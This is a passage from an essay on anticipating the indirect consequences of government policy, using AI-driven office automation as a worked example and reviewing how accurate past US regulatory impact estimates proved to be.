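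Staff should record, next to each combined forecast, what a simple rule would have predicted on the same day. For ride-hailing, this could be the current share and the share in 2030 if recent growth continues. If the panel does no better than the trend line over several years, the legislature should use the trend line and save the money. Panels have repeatedly forecast AI capabilities too low, so it would be reasonable to give the trend considerable weight there from the start.

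Forecasts are harder to score when the decision concerns decades. An agency can ask forecasters about the same development one, five and fifteen years ahead, so that some outcomes are known early enough to reveal bad methods. For rare disasters, it should let forecasters give probabilities well below 10 per cent and use a logarithmic score, which penalises them heavily for giving a very low probability to something that then happens. It can also ask for a separate forecast under each version of a bill, but it can score only the forecasts for the version that passes.

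## How indirect consequences can be traced before a decision

A government has to find indirect effects before forecasters can estimate how likely they are. In 1971, a year before Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment, Black described a way to search for them. Several other methods can help with parts of that search.

### Collect, screen, analyse and compare

The first step is to collect suspected effects from as many people as possible. The department behind a policy usually knows some of its side effects, and interested parties will point out others, but Black thought relying on them was too haphazard. He wanted staff to present the proposal to people who had never considered it and record every suggestion they made. Many suggestions would be worthless or repeated, so staff would classify each one and set aside the duplicates. New ideas become rarer as suggestions accumulate,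 which roughly indicates when to stop searching.

Staff then give each distinct idea a quick pass-or-fail test and keep the result to reuse when the same idea turns up again. Black's example of an efficient rule was the American Patent Office's refusal to patent perpetual-motion machines, because physics rules them out. Most screening rules are less safe, so he wanted new people to review the rejections from time to time, and he thought staff turnover helped.

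Ideas that pass screening go on to in-depth analysis. Analysts build a model of the situation, list the information the model needs, divide up the work and combine the results. Black told the screening team to spend little time on effects that were plainly trivial or plainly enormous. The team was to send the enormous ones straight to senior managers with a request for a major study, and use its own time on the doubtful cases.

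Finally, the analysts draw up a table with a row for every policy under consideration, including doing nothing, and a column for every consequence. They assign each cell a probability and a value, and include costs that fall outside the agency's budget. Filling in a single cell may take a large research project. A decision-maker can then use the completed table to choose, for example, the policy with the highest expected net value.

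Black acknowledged that many important causal links have never been studied because no scholar took an interest in them. Analysis is often manageable once someone has asked the question, he wrote, "but who is to pose the question?" Data are missing for much the same reason, since statistical offices count what people already think important. Models have a more basic problem. A model-builder in the social sciences keeps the few strongest relationships and deliberately leaves out the rest, including the second-order effects, so an economist won't find side effects in a standard model of employment. Putting everything back does not work either, because the model would grow until it covered the whole of society.

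### A worked example: automating entry-level office work

Suppose a government wants firms to adopt AI faster, so it offers a tax break on systems that do entry-level office work, such as bookkeeping, routine legal research and customer service. The direct effect is that firms automate this work sooner.

The futures wheel, devised by the American futurist Jerome Glenn in the early 1970s, is a quick way to look for indirect consequences. A group writes the direct effect in the middle of a sheet, draws a ring of immediate consequences around it, asks what each of those would lead to, and draws another ring. Here the first ring might contain lower junior hiring, higher output per worker, lower tax revenue from wages and more spending on software. In the outer rings, lower junior hiring leads to fewer people trained, and then to fewer senior accountants and lawyers ten or fifteen years later.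 A dozen people can fill in a wheel in an afternoon, and because they extend one another's branches, they may consider effects outside their own fields, such as an engineer thinking about pensions.

Wheels also grow quickly. If every effect leads to four more, there are 4 effects after one step, 20 after two and 84 (4 + 16 + 64) after three. If the group follows only the two most important effects from each set of four, it has to consider 28 (4 + 8 + 16). But it may then miss a serious effect that follows from a first-ring effect it dropped as unimportant.

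The worry about senior staff depends on four links: firms cut junior hiring because of the tax break, fewer people get trained, the number of experienced staff falls, and employers still need experienced staff. If each link has a 70 per cent chance given the one before, the whole chain has a chance of 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. People often overestimate the probability of such chains, because detail makes a story more convincing. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an experiment with professional forecasters. One group judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that Washington and Moscow would then break off relations. It gave higher estimates than a second group, which judged the chance of a break in relations for any reason.

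### Evidence for each link

The evidence is strongest for the link to hiring. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, published a report on American white-collar jobs. Irwin and Brown (2026) describe the observed changes in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average, while in the economy as a whole it barely moved.

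The report's headline figure of 1.5 million missing jobs is an estimate of the gap between actual employment and a continuation of the trend from 2005 to 2019. Levanon, the institute's chief economist, had earlier used the faster growth of 2015 to 2019 for a similar group of industries and got about 3 million in *Three Million Missing Jobs*. The choice of baseline can double the estimate. The researchers also caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for part of the gap. Their warning that young workers will lose the chance to gain experience is a conjecture.

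Payroll records make AI a more likely cause of the fall in young workers' employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to other workers, after controlling for shocks that hit whole firms. Experienced workers' employment stayed stable. The losses were greatest in occupations where AI replaces tasks rather than just assisting with them. A general rise in interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern.

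Researchers disagree about whether the damage falls mainly on wages or employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared occupations by how much their members actually use AI. They found real wage growth 6.7 per cent lower in highly exposed occupations after 2023, and no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms adjusted mainly through employment rather than pay. Age may explain part of the difference, since a fall in employment among 22-year-olds can disappear in the average for a whole occupation.

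There is much less evidence for the later links. Greathouse (2026), in *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice*, argues that firms that automate junior tasks without replacing the learning those tasks provide will run short of managers. This is a reasonable opinion, but still an opinion. The Brookings Institution and Opportunity@Work, which promotes careers for people without degrees, counted about 11 million workers without degrees in exposed "gateway" jobs that lead to better ones, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI is putting key entry-level jobs at risk for workers without degrees*. The count shows how many careers pass through these jobs, but not that employers will later lack experienced people. No data could show that yet, because the people who would be senior staff in 2038 are still in their twenties.

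The last link, that employers will still need those people, looks the weakest. The credit insurer Coface and a French research group tracked job vacancies in France and found a shortfall in vacancies for exposed occupations at every level of experience, according to IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026). Vacancies were down 14 per cent for jobs needing less than a year's experience and 16 per cent for those needing more than four, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study cannot isolate AI's share of the fall. But if firms want fewer experienced people as well, a smaller supply of them would not necessarily cause a shortage. An official should therefore put the estimate for this link below 70 per cent until better evidence appears.

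The effect on tax revenue could go either way. Edlich and Slok put the loss of labour income at $28 billion a year. If all of it became profit, and the government taxed wages at 30 per cent and profits at 20 per cent, it would lose $8.4 billion in tax on wages and gain $5.6 billion in tax on profits, a net loss of $2.8 billion. Growth could outweigh that loss. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that the most affected white-collar industries produce more than 40 per cent of American output, and that their output kept growing over three years while their employment shrank.

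### Loops, stocks and games

Effects often feed back into their causes. Causal-loop diagrams show this feedback, which a futures wheel leaves out because it only spreads outward. An arrow gets a plus sign if the two things it connects move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. A loop with an odd number of minus signs is balancing, meaning it counteracts a change, and a loop with an even number is reinforcing.

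The tax break sets off at least one balancing loop and one reinforcing loop. In the balancing loop, more junior hiring leads to more experienced staff (plus), which lowers senior pay (minus). Higher senior pay increases junior hiring (plus), because firms would rather train people than bid for them, so a shortage of experienced staff would tend to correct itself. In the reinforcing loop, more junior hiring again leads to more experienced staff (plus), which reduces dependence on AI (minus), and more dependence on AI reduces junior hiring (minus). The diagram shows an analyst two opposing forces to investigate, but not which is stronger or how soon either will act.

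For that, analysts use stock-and-flow models, which the engineer Jay Forrester developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from the late 1950s. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as water in a bath, and flows fill or drain it:

next year's stock = this year's stock + inflow − outflow

In an invented profession, 4 per cent of the 100,000 senior staff leave each year. The profession hires 10,000 juniors a year, and 4,000 of each intake become senior after five years, so the number of seniors stays constant. The tax break then cuts junior hiring by a quarter. For five years the number of seniors doesn't change, so a review in year five would find nothing wrong. Promotions then fall to 3,000 a year, and by the end of year seven there are about 98,000 seniors. If the government notices this 2 per cent fall and restores hiring at once, the number still falls for five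 more years, to about 93,800, because the smaller intakes have yet to reach senior level. The final loss is about three times the loss that prompted the government to act.

Governments can run a policy game to explore how people might change their behaviour to get round a rule, which diagrams and equations don't help much with. In the game, people play the affected parties and respond to one another's moves over several rounds. In a game about the tax break, the person playing an accountancy firm might rename its existing software to qualify. Another, playing a university, might start selling a fifth year of study as a substitute for the lost first job. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped to run war games for American officials, remarked that even a brilliant analyst cannot list the things that would never occur to him. Players with different interests can think of some of them. A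 single game can reveal possibilities, but its outcome doesn't show how likely they are.

### Filling in the table

The analysts can use these results to fill in Black's table. The figures below are invented and are in billions of dollars. The third policy gives the tax break only to firms that maintain their training places.

| Policy | Chance of output gain (+10) | Chance of senior shortage (−20) | Chance of revenue loss (−3) | Training cost | Expected net value |
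|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30% | 12% | 30% | 0 | −0.3 |
| Tax break | 70% | 24% | 70% | 0 | 0.1 |
| Tax break with training condition | 60% | 10% | 60% | −1 | 1.2 |

The training condition is better only if a shortage would cost more than about $12 billion. If it would cost $10 billion instead of $20 billion, the plain tax break is better, by 2.5 to 2.2. An agency with money for one more study should therefore spend it on estimating the cost of a shortage rather than refining the estimate of lost revenue. Black recommended using the table this way, to compare the value of better information with the price of getting it.

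He also warned that a single total doesn't show who gains and who loses. Here firms gain early, while people now at school bear much of the loss. A minister should see the figures for each group as well as the total.

### How well people reason about such systems

Psychologists have tested this kind of reasoning by letting people govern simulated places. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner explained the idea playfully in a 1983 lecture, *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität*. He said that people who write to newspapers about politics think they could do much better than the politicians, so his team gave them a chance to try.

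In the best-known of these studies, students each played the mayor of Lohhausen, a simulated small town with a watch factory. *Complex Problem Solving* (Dörner and Funke, 2017) reports that the simulation had more than 2,000 variables and covered ten years of government in ten hours. The students heard about problems ranging from youth unemployment to the tiles in the swimming pool, and had to decide for themselves what to do. Many of the 48 mayors ruined the town, according to *Dietrich Dorner* (2008), a blog post on Dörner's work.

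Dörner compared the best mayors with the worst. The best worked out what a vague goal such as "better" housing meant and then pursued it fairly steadily. They made more decisions and supported each main measure with several smaller ones. The worst worked on whichever problem looked most serious until they noticed another, or became absorbed in a detail. Across the simulations, some players who did badly became aggressive and threatened to execute workers for sabotage when a factory's output fell. Comparing extremes exaggerates how much people differ, but it does show how they fail.

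Other simulations tested delayed side effects more directly. In one from Dörner's *The Logic of Failure* (1990), players helped the Moro, a herding people in a dry region. Wells allowed larger herds, which overgrazed the land, and famine could follow. In a similar simulation called Tanaland, players improved the food supply and medical care, the population grew, and all went well for the first three of six sessions. Famine typically came around month 88, according to a blog post on Dörner's book *The Logic of Failure*.

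John Sterman, a system dynamics researcher at MIT, used much simpler systems, so complexity alone could not explain the errors. In the experiment reported in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (1989), 49 people, including students, economists and company presidents, managed investment in a small simulated economy. Demand rose once and then stayed constant, but players still produced large booms and slumps, and their average costs were more than 30 times the lowest possible. They tended to forget equipment they had ordered but not yet received, so they ordered it again.

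In Sterman's beer game, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory order from one another with delays. Customers buy four cases a week until week five, when they start buying eight. Among the 11 teams Sterman analysed, average costs were about ten times the optimum. He and Linda Booth Sweeney later asked 212 MIT graduate students to sketch the emissions path that would stabilise carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. About 84 per cent drew physically impossible paths, often because more gas was still entering the atmosphere than leaving it. An official who makes the same mistake about accountants will expect their number to recover as soon as hiring does.

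Neither intelligence nor training reliably improves how well people manage simulated complex systems. The Lohhausen team found that staying calm predicted success, but scores on intelligence tests did not. However, Funke (1995), in *Experimental Research on Complex Problem Solving*, reports a later study of the Moro simulation in which every part of an intelligence test correlated with performance. He also describes a neglected part of the Lohhausen study in which two groups of mayors received training, one in general strategy and the other in more concrete tactics. They called the training helpful but did no better than the untrained group. Dörner and Funke describe another experiment in which training improved what people knew about a system but not how well they controlled it. Specific feedback on performance did help.

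These results are a good reason to write down the stocks and delays and have a computer calculate the accumulation, rather than rely on a clever adviser's intuition. They are less informative about a ministry, which has specialists and months to work, while the players had only hours to learn an unfamiliar system. But the players saw the effects of their decisions within minutes, whereas a ministry may wait ten years.

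### The car, and the argument from perversity

Herman Kahn, who founded the Hudson Institute, doubted that early studies of a technology could ever be good enough to decide its fate. In *Technological Innovation*, Kahn, Brown and Martel imagine an official study of the car in 1890. If it had correctly predicted 50,000 American deaths a year, they argue, the authorities would have banned the car, although Americans later proved willing to accept that toll. Even a good study would probably have missed the car's influence on sexual morals in the 1920s and how car factories would help win the Second World War. They add that people who look for third-order effects often get the first-order facts wrong.

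I find the claim about sexual morals hard to dispute, but a study of the car did not need to foresee changes in courtship to be useful. If it had foreseen only the crashes, a government could have introduced driving tests and safer roads decades earlier. Governments also had options between approval and a ban. In one of the essay's own examples, Bermuda limited drivers to 20 miles an hour and had almost no fatal accidents except those involving cyclists. A government can also repeat the study, since observers in 1920 could see much that was invisible in 1890.

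Kahn and colleagues concede that such studies often teach a great deal. They object mainly to a rule that innovators must prove a product safe before selling it, and they make a strong point that this rule can lead to mistakes of omission. American regulators banned the sweetener cyclamate in 1969 on evidence that later studies failed to confirm, and the ban cost industry an estimated $120 million. Black's table partly guards against such mistakes because it gives doing nothing its own row and counts its disadvantages like those of any other option.

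The economist Albert Hirschman raised a political objection in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), showing that for two centuries opponents of reform had predicted it would achieve the opposite of its aim. They used this argument against the French Revolution, votes for the poor and the welfare state. A warning that people make against every proposal gives little information about the one being considered. An office that specialises in unintended consequences could easily start producing such warnings.

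Hirschman acknowledged that perverse effects happen. Black gives the familiar example of prohibition, which creates black markets and supports criminals who go on to corrupt others. But a side effect is perverse only if it more than cancels the intended benefit, and most fall well short of that. For example, people drive more when engines are more efficient, but at least two-thirds of the fuel saving remains. The best defence is to make critics fill in the same cells as everyone else. Someone who says that the tax break will leave the country without accountants should have to say how many accountants it will lose, by when and with what probability, and should apply the same test to the policy they prefer. Analysts should also list the welcome side effects, which opponents have no reason to mention.

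### Simulating policy with AI

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, has proposed that governments build AI simulation into the centre of government so that ministers can test the probable consequences of a decision before they commit to it, The National reports. Politicians would still decide which risks to accept. The proposal does not establish that such simulations predict consequences correctly.

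The closest tests measure how well language models can simulate people's survey answers. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and had a language model play each of them. The model matched participants' answers to a standard social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Models have improved greatly since then, but predicting survey answers is a narrower task than predicting how people will respond to a law over ten years, as employers, workers and officials react to one another. AI systems are also weak at conditional forecasts, which is another reason for caution.

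A fair test of these simulations would use policies adopted after the model's training data end. Before a policy took effect, officials would record the simulated consequences, along with predictions from a simple trend or from an ordinary group of civil servants using a futures wheel. They would later compare them all with the outcome. Until someone does this for policies like the one under discussion, a simulation is best used as one more source of suggestions. It should be good at this, because a language model can propose hundreds of possible effects, sort out the duplicates and play a dozen interest groups in a game, which removes much of the clerical labour that Black's first two steps required.

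### What officials would need

The first consideration is time. Black thought that an assessment would have more influence if it reached decision-makers before they had committed themselves to a programme. He also thought that assessments in his day were usually rushed and underfunded. Some of the delay is avoidable. He pointed out that opinion pollsters collect sound data on a new issue quickly, while statistical agencies are very slow.

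The staff also have to come from several disciplines, or they will trace only the effects they already know how to study. When the National Academy of Engineering ran a trial assessment of teaching aids in the 1960s, it covered only universities, mainly because most of its task force worked in higher education. Black wanted specialists to produce results that fit together rather than separate reports. In the automation example, a tax economist has to be able to use the labour economist's figure for missing juniors.

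People affected by a policy often already know what is wrong with it. In *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, Andrews argues for involving them while they can still change a technology's course. He cites a computerised system for doctors' orders that was meant to reduce medical errors. Patient deaths rose after it was introduced because it did not work as expected in real hospitals.

Britain's probation service had the same problem on a larger scale. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) recounts how the Ministry of Justice handed low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies in 2014 and paid them partly by results. There was no pilot, and probation staff objected. Reoffending figures took two years to arrive and could not be attributed to particular companies, so the ministry could not measure the results it was paying for. The number of new offences per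 reoffender rose by 22 per cent, and ending the contracts early cost £467 million. Gilbert thinks anyone working in the field could have explained the flaw beforehand.

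## How official impact estimates compare with what happened

Many governments require impact assessment, the most widespread legal duty to look ahead before adopting a rule or approving a project. The assessments leave figures on record that researchers can later compare with what happened. These comparisons, mostly of American environmental rules, show that officials often misjudge direct costs and overestimate them more often than they underestimate them. The research contains little evidence about second-order effects, because officials seldom estimate them and researchers seldom go back to measure them.

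### Who must assess, and when

The United States requires federal agencies to produce two kinds of impact estimate. The National Environmental Policy Act requires an environmental study, for example before an agency builds a dam or licenses a pipeline. Since 1981, presidential orders have also required agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of proposed rules, a process called regulatory impact assessment. Executive Order 12866, from 1993, applies this requirement to "significant" rules, such as those that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year.

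The agency publishes its estimate with the draft rule. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews it, and the public can comment before the rule becomes final. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) point out in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* that officials know least about a rule at this stage, because nobody has tried it yet.

Congress has no such duty when it writes a statute. The European Commission assesses its important proposals before sending them to the European Parliament and the member governments, who can then rewrite them. The assessment for the EU's AI Act appeared in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released. Legislators later added rules for general-purpose models that the assessment had not covered.

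### Where indirect effects drop out

Analysts measure a rule's effects against a baseline, which is an estimate of what would happen without the rule. Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to spend $2 million each on filters, or $200 million in total. If 30 of them would have closed anyway, the true total is $140 million, even though the agency was right about the price of a filter. The benefits are also smaller, because those 30 factories would have stopped polluting without the rule. Analysts also tend to hold prices, ownership and habits fixed in the baseline, for the same reasons that economic modelers leave out side effects, so their estimates omit any consequences that come from changes in these things.

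Impact estimates leave out some effects because analysts treat them as part of another project. For decades, federal regulations required agencies to consider indirect environmental effects that were later or farther away but still reasonably foreseeable. The White House's environmental council withdrew those regulations in 2025. In May of that year, the Supreme Court ruled on an 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry crude oil. If oil companies drill more because the railway exists, that is a second-order effect. The Court held that the federal board that approved the line did not have to study pollution from extra drilling at one end or refining at the other, because these were separate projects outside the board's authority.

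Other effects appear in the document but are left out of the total, which includes only effects with a money value. Even large, well-studied effects can be left out this way. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote in a rule on gas-burning turbines that it "is no longer monetizing the benefits from PM2.5 and ozone", as quoted in Random Lengths News' *When Lives Don't Count* (2026). PM2.5 means fine particles, which damage the heart and lungs. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency thought its earlier figures implied too much certainty. It will still report how far emissions fall while it considers other techniques. The change does not abolish emission limits, because the Clean Air Act largely excludes comparisons of costs and benefits when those limits are set. But when a summary gives costs in dollars and benefits in tons,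 readers can easily treat the benefits as zero.

Impact estimates can also miss effects that come too late. Most analyses cover a fixed number of years and leave out anything that happens afterward. Within that period, discounting gives later effects less weight.

### How discounting shrinks the future

Discounting converts a future benefit into the sum that would be worth as much today:

present value = future value ÷ (1 + r)^T

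Here r is the yearly discount rate and T the number of years. The usual justification is that money invested now would grow, and that people in the future will probably be richer. For a benefit of $1 million, the results are:

| Years until the benefit | At 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $820,000 | $744,000 | $508,000 |
| 30 | $552,000 | $412,000 | $131,000 |
| 100 | $138,000 | $52,000 | $1,150 |

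The choice of discount rate changes the value of a benefit ten years away by less than half, but it changes the value of a benefit a century away 120-fold. At 7 per cent, a government should refuse to spend $1,200 today to prevent a certain loss of $1 million in 100 years.

The discount rate can also determine which of two policies is better, even when everyone agrees on the forecasts. In the invented example of a tax break for office automation, adding a training condition was worthwhile only if a shortage of senior staff would cost more than about $12 billion, and the analysts put that cost at $20 billion. Suppose the shortage comes after fifteen years and all the other costs and benefits come immediately. The $20 billion is then worth $12.8 billion today at 3 per cent, so the condition is still narrowly worthwhile. At 7 per cent it is worth $7.2 billion, so the tax break is better without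 the condition.

American guidance on the discount rate has changed twice since 2023. In Circular A-4 of 2003, OMB told agencies to use both 3 and 7 per cent. The 3 per cent rate approximates the rate at which savers exchange present spending for future spending, and the 7 per cent rate approximates the return on private investment. In November 2023 OMB lowered the rate to 2 per cent. The National Law Review reports that the new circular dropped the 7 per cent rate and gradually reduced the default rate for distant effects, to 1.1 per cent for effects in 2164 to 2172.

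In January 2025, the White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* told OMB to bring back the 2003 version of Circular A-4. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) confirms that OMB did so. An agency assessing a rule in 2026 therefore has to report results at discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent, and may add a lower rate if the rule affects future generations. For federal programmes and public investment, OMB reinstated guidance from 1992 with a standard rate of 7 per cent. OMB also publishes lower rates every year, but these do not apply to regulatory analysis, according to its *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026).

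Economists disagree about the right discount rate. Cordes, who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, thought its proposed 1.7 per cent was falsely precise and suggested about 3 per cent, with alternatives from 2 to 5. The British government bases its rate on assumptions about people instead of market returns. It starts with 1.5 per cent because people prefer benefits sooner. It then takes expected growth of 2 per cent, multiplies it by 1.0, a measure of how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, and adds the result to get 3.5 per cent.

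The case for a discount rate that falls over time rests on uncertainty about the right rate. If it is equally likely to be 1 or 7 per cent, the average present value of $1 million in 100 years is about $185,000, the same as at a single rate of 1.7 per cent. Over ten years, the equivalent single rate is 3.5 per cent. The low rate dominates the average in the long run because the present value at the high rate is close to zero. Cordes accepts that published research gives this argument some support, but warns that the exact schedule of rates depends heavily on which rates one considers possible.

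### How far off the estimates were

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, economists at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, collected later studies of 25 environmental and workplace-safety rules. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), they found that agencies had overestimated the total direct cost of 12 rules and underestimated that of 6. The journal version, published the next year, covers 28 rules, with 14 overestimates and 3 underestimates. Because the number of underestimates fell, the economists must have dropped or reclassified some of the original cases as well as adding new ones.

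The institute later ran a second project, the Regulatory Performance Initiative, which made 34 comparisons of predictions with outcomes. It counted a prediction as accurate if it came within about 25 per cent of the outcome. None of the 12 cost predictions did, and 10 of them were too high. Predictions of benefits were somewhat more accurate. The project concluded that there was a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. The 10 cost overestimates are limited evidence of a stronger tendency, because four come from a single loan programme for sewage works and others from one study of household appliances.

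Fraas and colleagues reviewed 28 published studies of 13 EPA rules. They could tell whether the agency had misjudged the total cost for only three of the rules. Two of the three reviewers work for the EPA, but they report its errors freely.

| Review | Quantity compared | Cases | Too high | Too low | Accurate or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, working paper | Total cost | 25 | 12 | 6 | 7 |
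| Same study, journal version | Total cost | 28 | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| Regulatory Performance Initiative | Cost | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Regulatory Performance Initiative | Benefit or effectiveness | 22 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Fraas and colleagues | Total cost | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraas and colleagues | Cost per unit | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The reviews overlap, since Fraas and colleagues included studies from the institute's second project, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

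Harrington and colleagues found that many estimates of total cost were wrong because agencies expected rules to remove more pollution than they did, as in the example of the 100 factories. For ordinary EPA and workplace-safety rules, estimates of the cost per unit were too low about as often as they were too high. Overestimating the quantity does less damage than it might seem to, because costs and benefits shrink together. A rule whose benefits are three times its costs still passes a cost-benefit test if both turn out a third smaller.

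The best-known case is the American programme to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations by letting companies trade permits to pollute. The EPA estimated that the programme would cost $700 million to $1.5 billion a year in its first years, and researchers later put the actual cost at $700 million to $900 million. The agency overestimated the cost per unit over the longer run, but by far less than industry, whose early estimates ran as high as $1,500 a ton. Permits sold for about $150 a ton in the late 1990s. Environmentalists and officials cited the gap between those two prices as proof that governments exaggerate costs, although the higher figure came from industry.

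Cost estimates for public works, by contrast, are usually too low. Robert Moses, who built much of modern New York's infrastructure, deliberately gave legislators low figures and asked for more money once construction had begun. Harrington and colleagues attribute the difference to who has a reason to object. A builder and the agency paying for the work both want the project to go ahead, so neither points out a low estimate. Companies facing a new rule will complain if the regulator understates their costs, but have little reason to correct an overstatement. A government that both funds and regulates a technology should therefore expect its spending estimates to be too low and its estimates of compliance costs to be too high.

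### Why the estimates miss

Firms often find cheaper ways to comply than officials assumed. When the EPA limited arsenic in drinking water in 2001, it left iron-based filters out of its analysis because they were still at the pilot stage. Many water systems later used them. For a 2004 rule on fumes from car painting, the agency expected most factories to install expensive equipment to clean their exhaust. Carmakers mostly changed the paint instead, and several had been working on this with their suppliers before the rule appeared. Fraas and colleagues found that the agency had given too little thought to innovation in 6 of the 13 rules.

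Assuming that innovation will arrive can be just as costly. The EPA's 2010 rule on renewable fuels relied on large volumes of ethanol made from grasses and farm waste, but the industry never produced them at the expected scale. The EPA also expected the switch to save money because petrol would cost almost twice as much per gallon as ethanol by 2022, but the two prices stayed close. In 2013 and 2014, the credits that fuel companies had to buy cost up to 1,400 per cent more than the EPA had estimated.

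Wrong baselines were even more common, affecting 8 of the 13 rules. The agency misjudged fuel prices and state laws, or did not notice that companies had already begun to clean up. For methyl bromide, a pesticide, it used average American strawberry yields to predict losses for California growers, whose farms are much more productive.

Firms also responded in ways that an engineer's cost estimate would not show. The EPA expected railways to rebuild most of their long-distance locomotives to a cleaner standard within ten years, because railways had always overhauled them on a regular schedule. The railways rebuilt only 6 per cent of the engines, possibly because they preferred to accept higher running costs. Some paper mills subject to a 1998 rule on bleaching cut their output of bleached paper. Under 10 of the 13 rules, companies complied differently from how the agency had expected. This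 is discouraging for anyone who wants to trace longer chains of consequences, because how firms comply is usually the first link.

The accuracy of benefit predictions also varied within a single rule. The same paper-mill rule cut chloroform almost exactly as the EPA had predicted, but cut benzene and similar chemicals by only about half as much, and had no detectable effect on airborne particles. A Food and Drug Administration rule meant to keep salmonella out of eggs had no detectable effect on illness.

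### Which rules anyone checks

These figures do not show how accurate official estimates are in general, because researchers study the rules for which they can get data. Half of the 28 studies that Fraas and colleagues reviewed concern power stations, which must report their emissions and operations in detail, and 11 concern the sulphur dioxide programme. The sample also includes many rules that let firms trade or average their emissions. Harrington and colleagues found that agencies consistently overestimated the cost per unit of such rules, so the sample probably exaggerates agencies' general tendency to overestimate costs. Academics also have a reason to choose rules that are likely to produce a surprising result.

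Resources for the Future tried to avoid this problem by studying whole classes of rules, such as every standard for toxic air pollution. The data were too poor, so it instead held competitions for research proposals and chose the winners partly for their originality. This was a sensible way to get good studies, but it was unlikely to produce a representative sample of rules.

Governments could supply the missing evidence, but they rarely measure outcomes carefully, even though every American administration since Jimmy Carter's has urged agencies to review existing rules. Harrington and colleagues observed that agencies had neither a legal mandate nor an incentive to do so, since the work takes staff time and may embarrass them. Agencies that do measure outcomes have usually been pressed to by someone outside, as when Congress in 1990 ordered the EPA to assess the Clean Air Act's first twenty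 years. A bill introduced in the Senate in 2019 would have required agencies to publish a plan for measuring a major rule's results when they adopted the rule. Fraas and colleagues recommend the same, because researchers who study a rule ten years later often find that nobody recorded what firms were doing before it.

### What happened beyond the direct costs

The reviews compare direct costs, which are what firms spend to comply. Harrington and colleagues left out indirect costs because they could not get figures for individual rules from before or after adoption. Fraas and colleagues call estimates of a rule's full cost to society "exceptionally rare". Models of the whole American economy from 1990 suggested that the long-run cost of regulation was 30 to 50 per cent higher than direct spending, once price rises in one industry had affected others. That figure covers regulation as a whole,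 so it cannot be used to judge whether officials foresaw the side effects of a particular rule.

Some of the underlying studies do identify second-order effects. When power stations began buying low-sulphur coal to meet the sulphur dioxide limits, railways with little competition charged isolated plants more to deliver it. Rules requiring special petrol in some areas split the fuel market and left fewer refiners competing in each part, which seems to have let them raise prices further. The EPA had not analysed market power in advance in either case.

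Permit trading had a larger side effect, on health. Trades moved pollution from power stations west of the Mississippi to the more crowded East. A study of the year 2002 estimated that this made the damage to health several billion dollars greater than if each plant had kept to its own allocation. The programme did well on a comparison of predicted and actual compliance costs, but that comparison would have left out the damage to health. These examples show that direct-cost estimates left out important side effects, but not how often, since researchers found them only where they had a particular reason to look.

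### Adding foresight to impact assessment

Since 2021, the European Commission's Better Regulation toolbox, the manual for officials who write its impact assessments, has included a chapter on strategic foresight. The chapter encourages officials to consider long-term trends when they define a problem and to test their options against scenarios. Scenario testing addresses a weakness in the American record. The EPA based its renewable-fuel analysis on a single forecast of fuel prices, and a scenario with cheap petrol would have shown how much the promised savings depended on that forecast.

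It is much less clear whether the chapter has changed any decisions. It is advice, and officials can add a page on long-term trends to a finished assessment without reconsidering the option they prefer. No well-known study has shown that a foresight exercise altered an estimate or reversed a choice. Researchers could look for such cases by comparing the criticisms of draft assessments published by the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board with the final versions, where officials explain how they responded. If a department had added a scenario at the board's request and then chosen a different option, those documents would contain a trace of it.

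## What legislatures have: technology assessment offices and committees for the future

Congress does not have to assess the laws it writes, but for 23 years it had an office that studied what new technologies might do. Its members have argued about replacing that office since it closed. Finland gave a similar task to a committee of politicians, and Britain gave one to a small office that writes short briefings. These bodies have helped legislators understand technology. There is much less evidence that they foresaw its effects, mainly because hardly anyone has compared their predictions with what happened.

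### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in October 1972. By law, its basic function was to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* lists its other duties, including tracing cause and effect where possible, comparing alternative ways of reaching the same goal and pointing out where data were missing.

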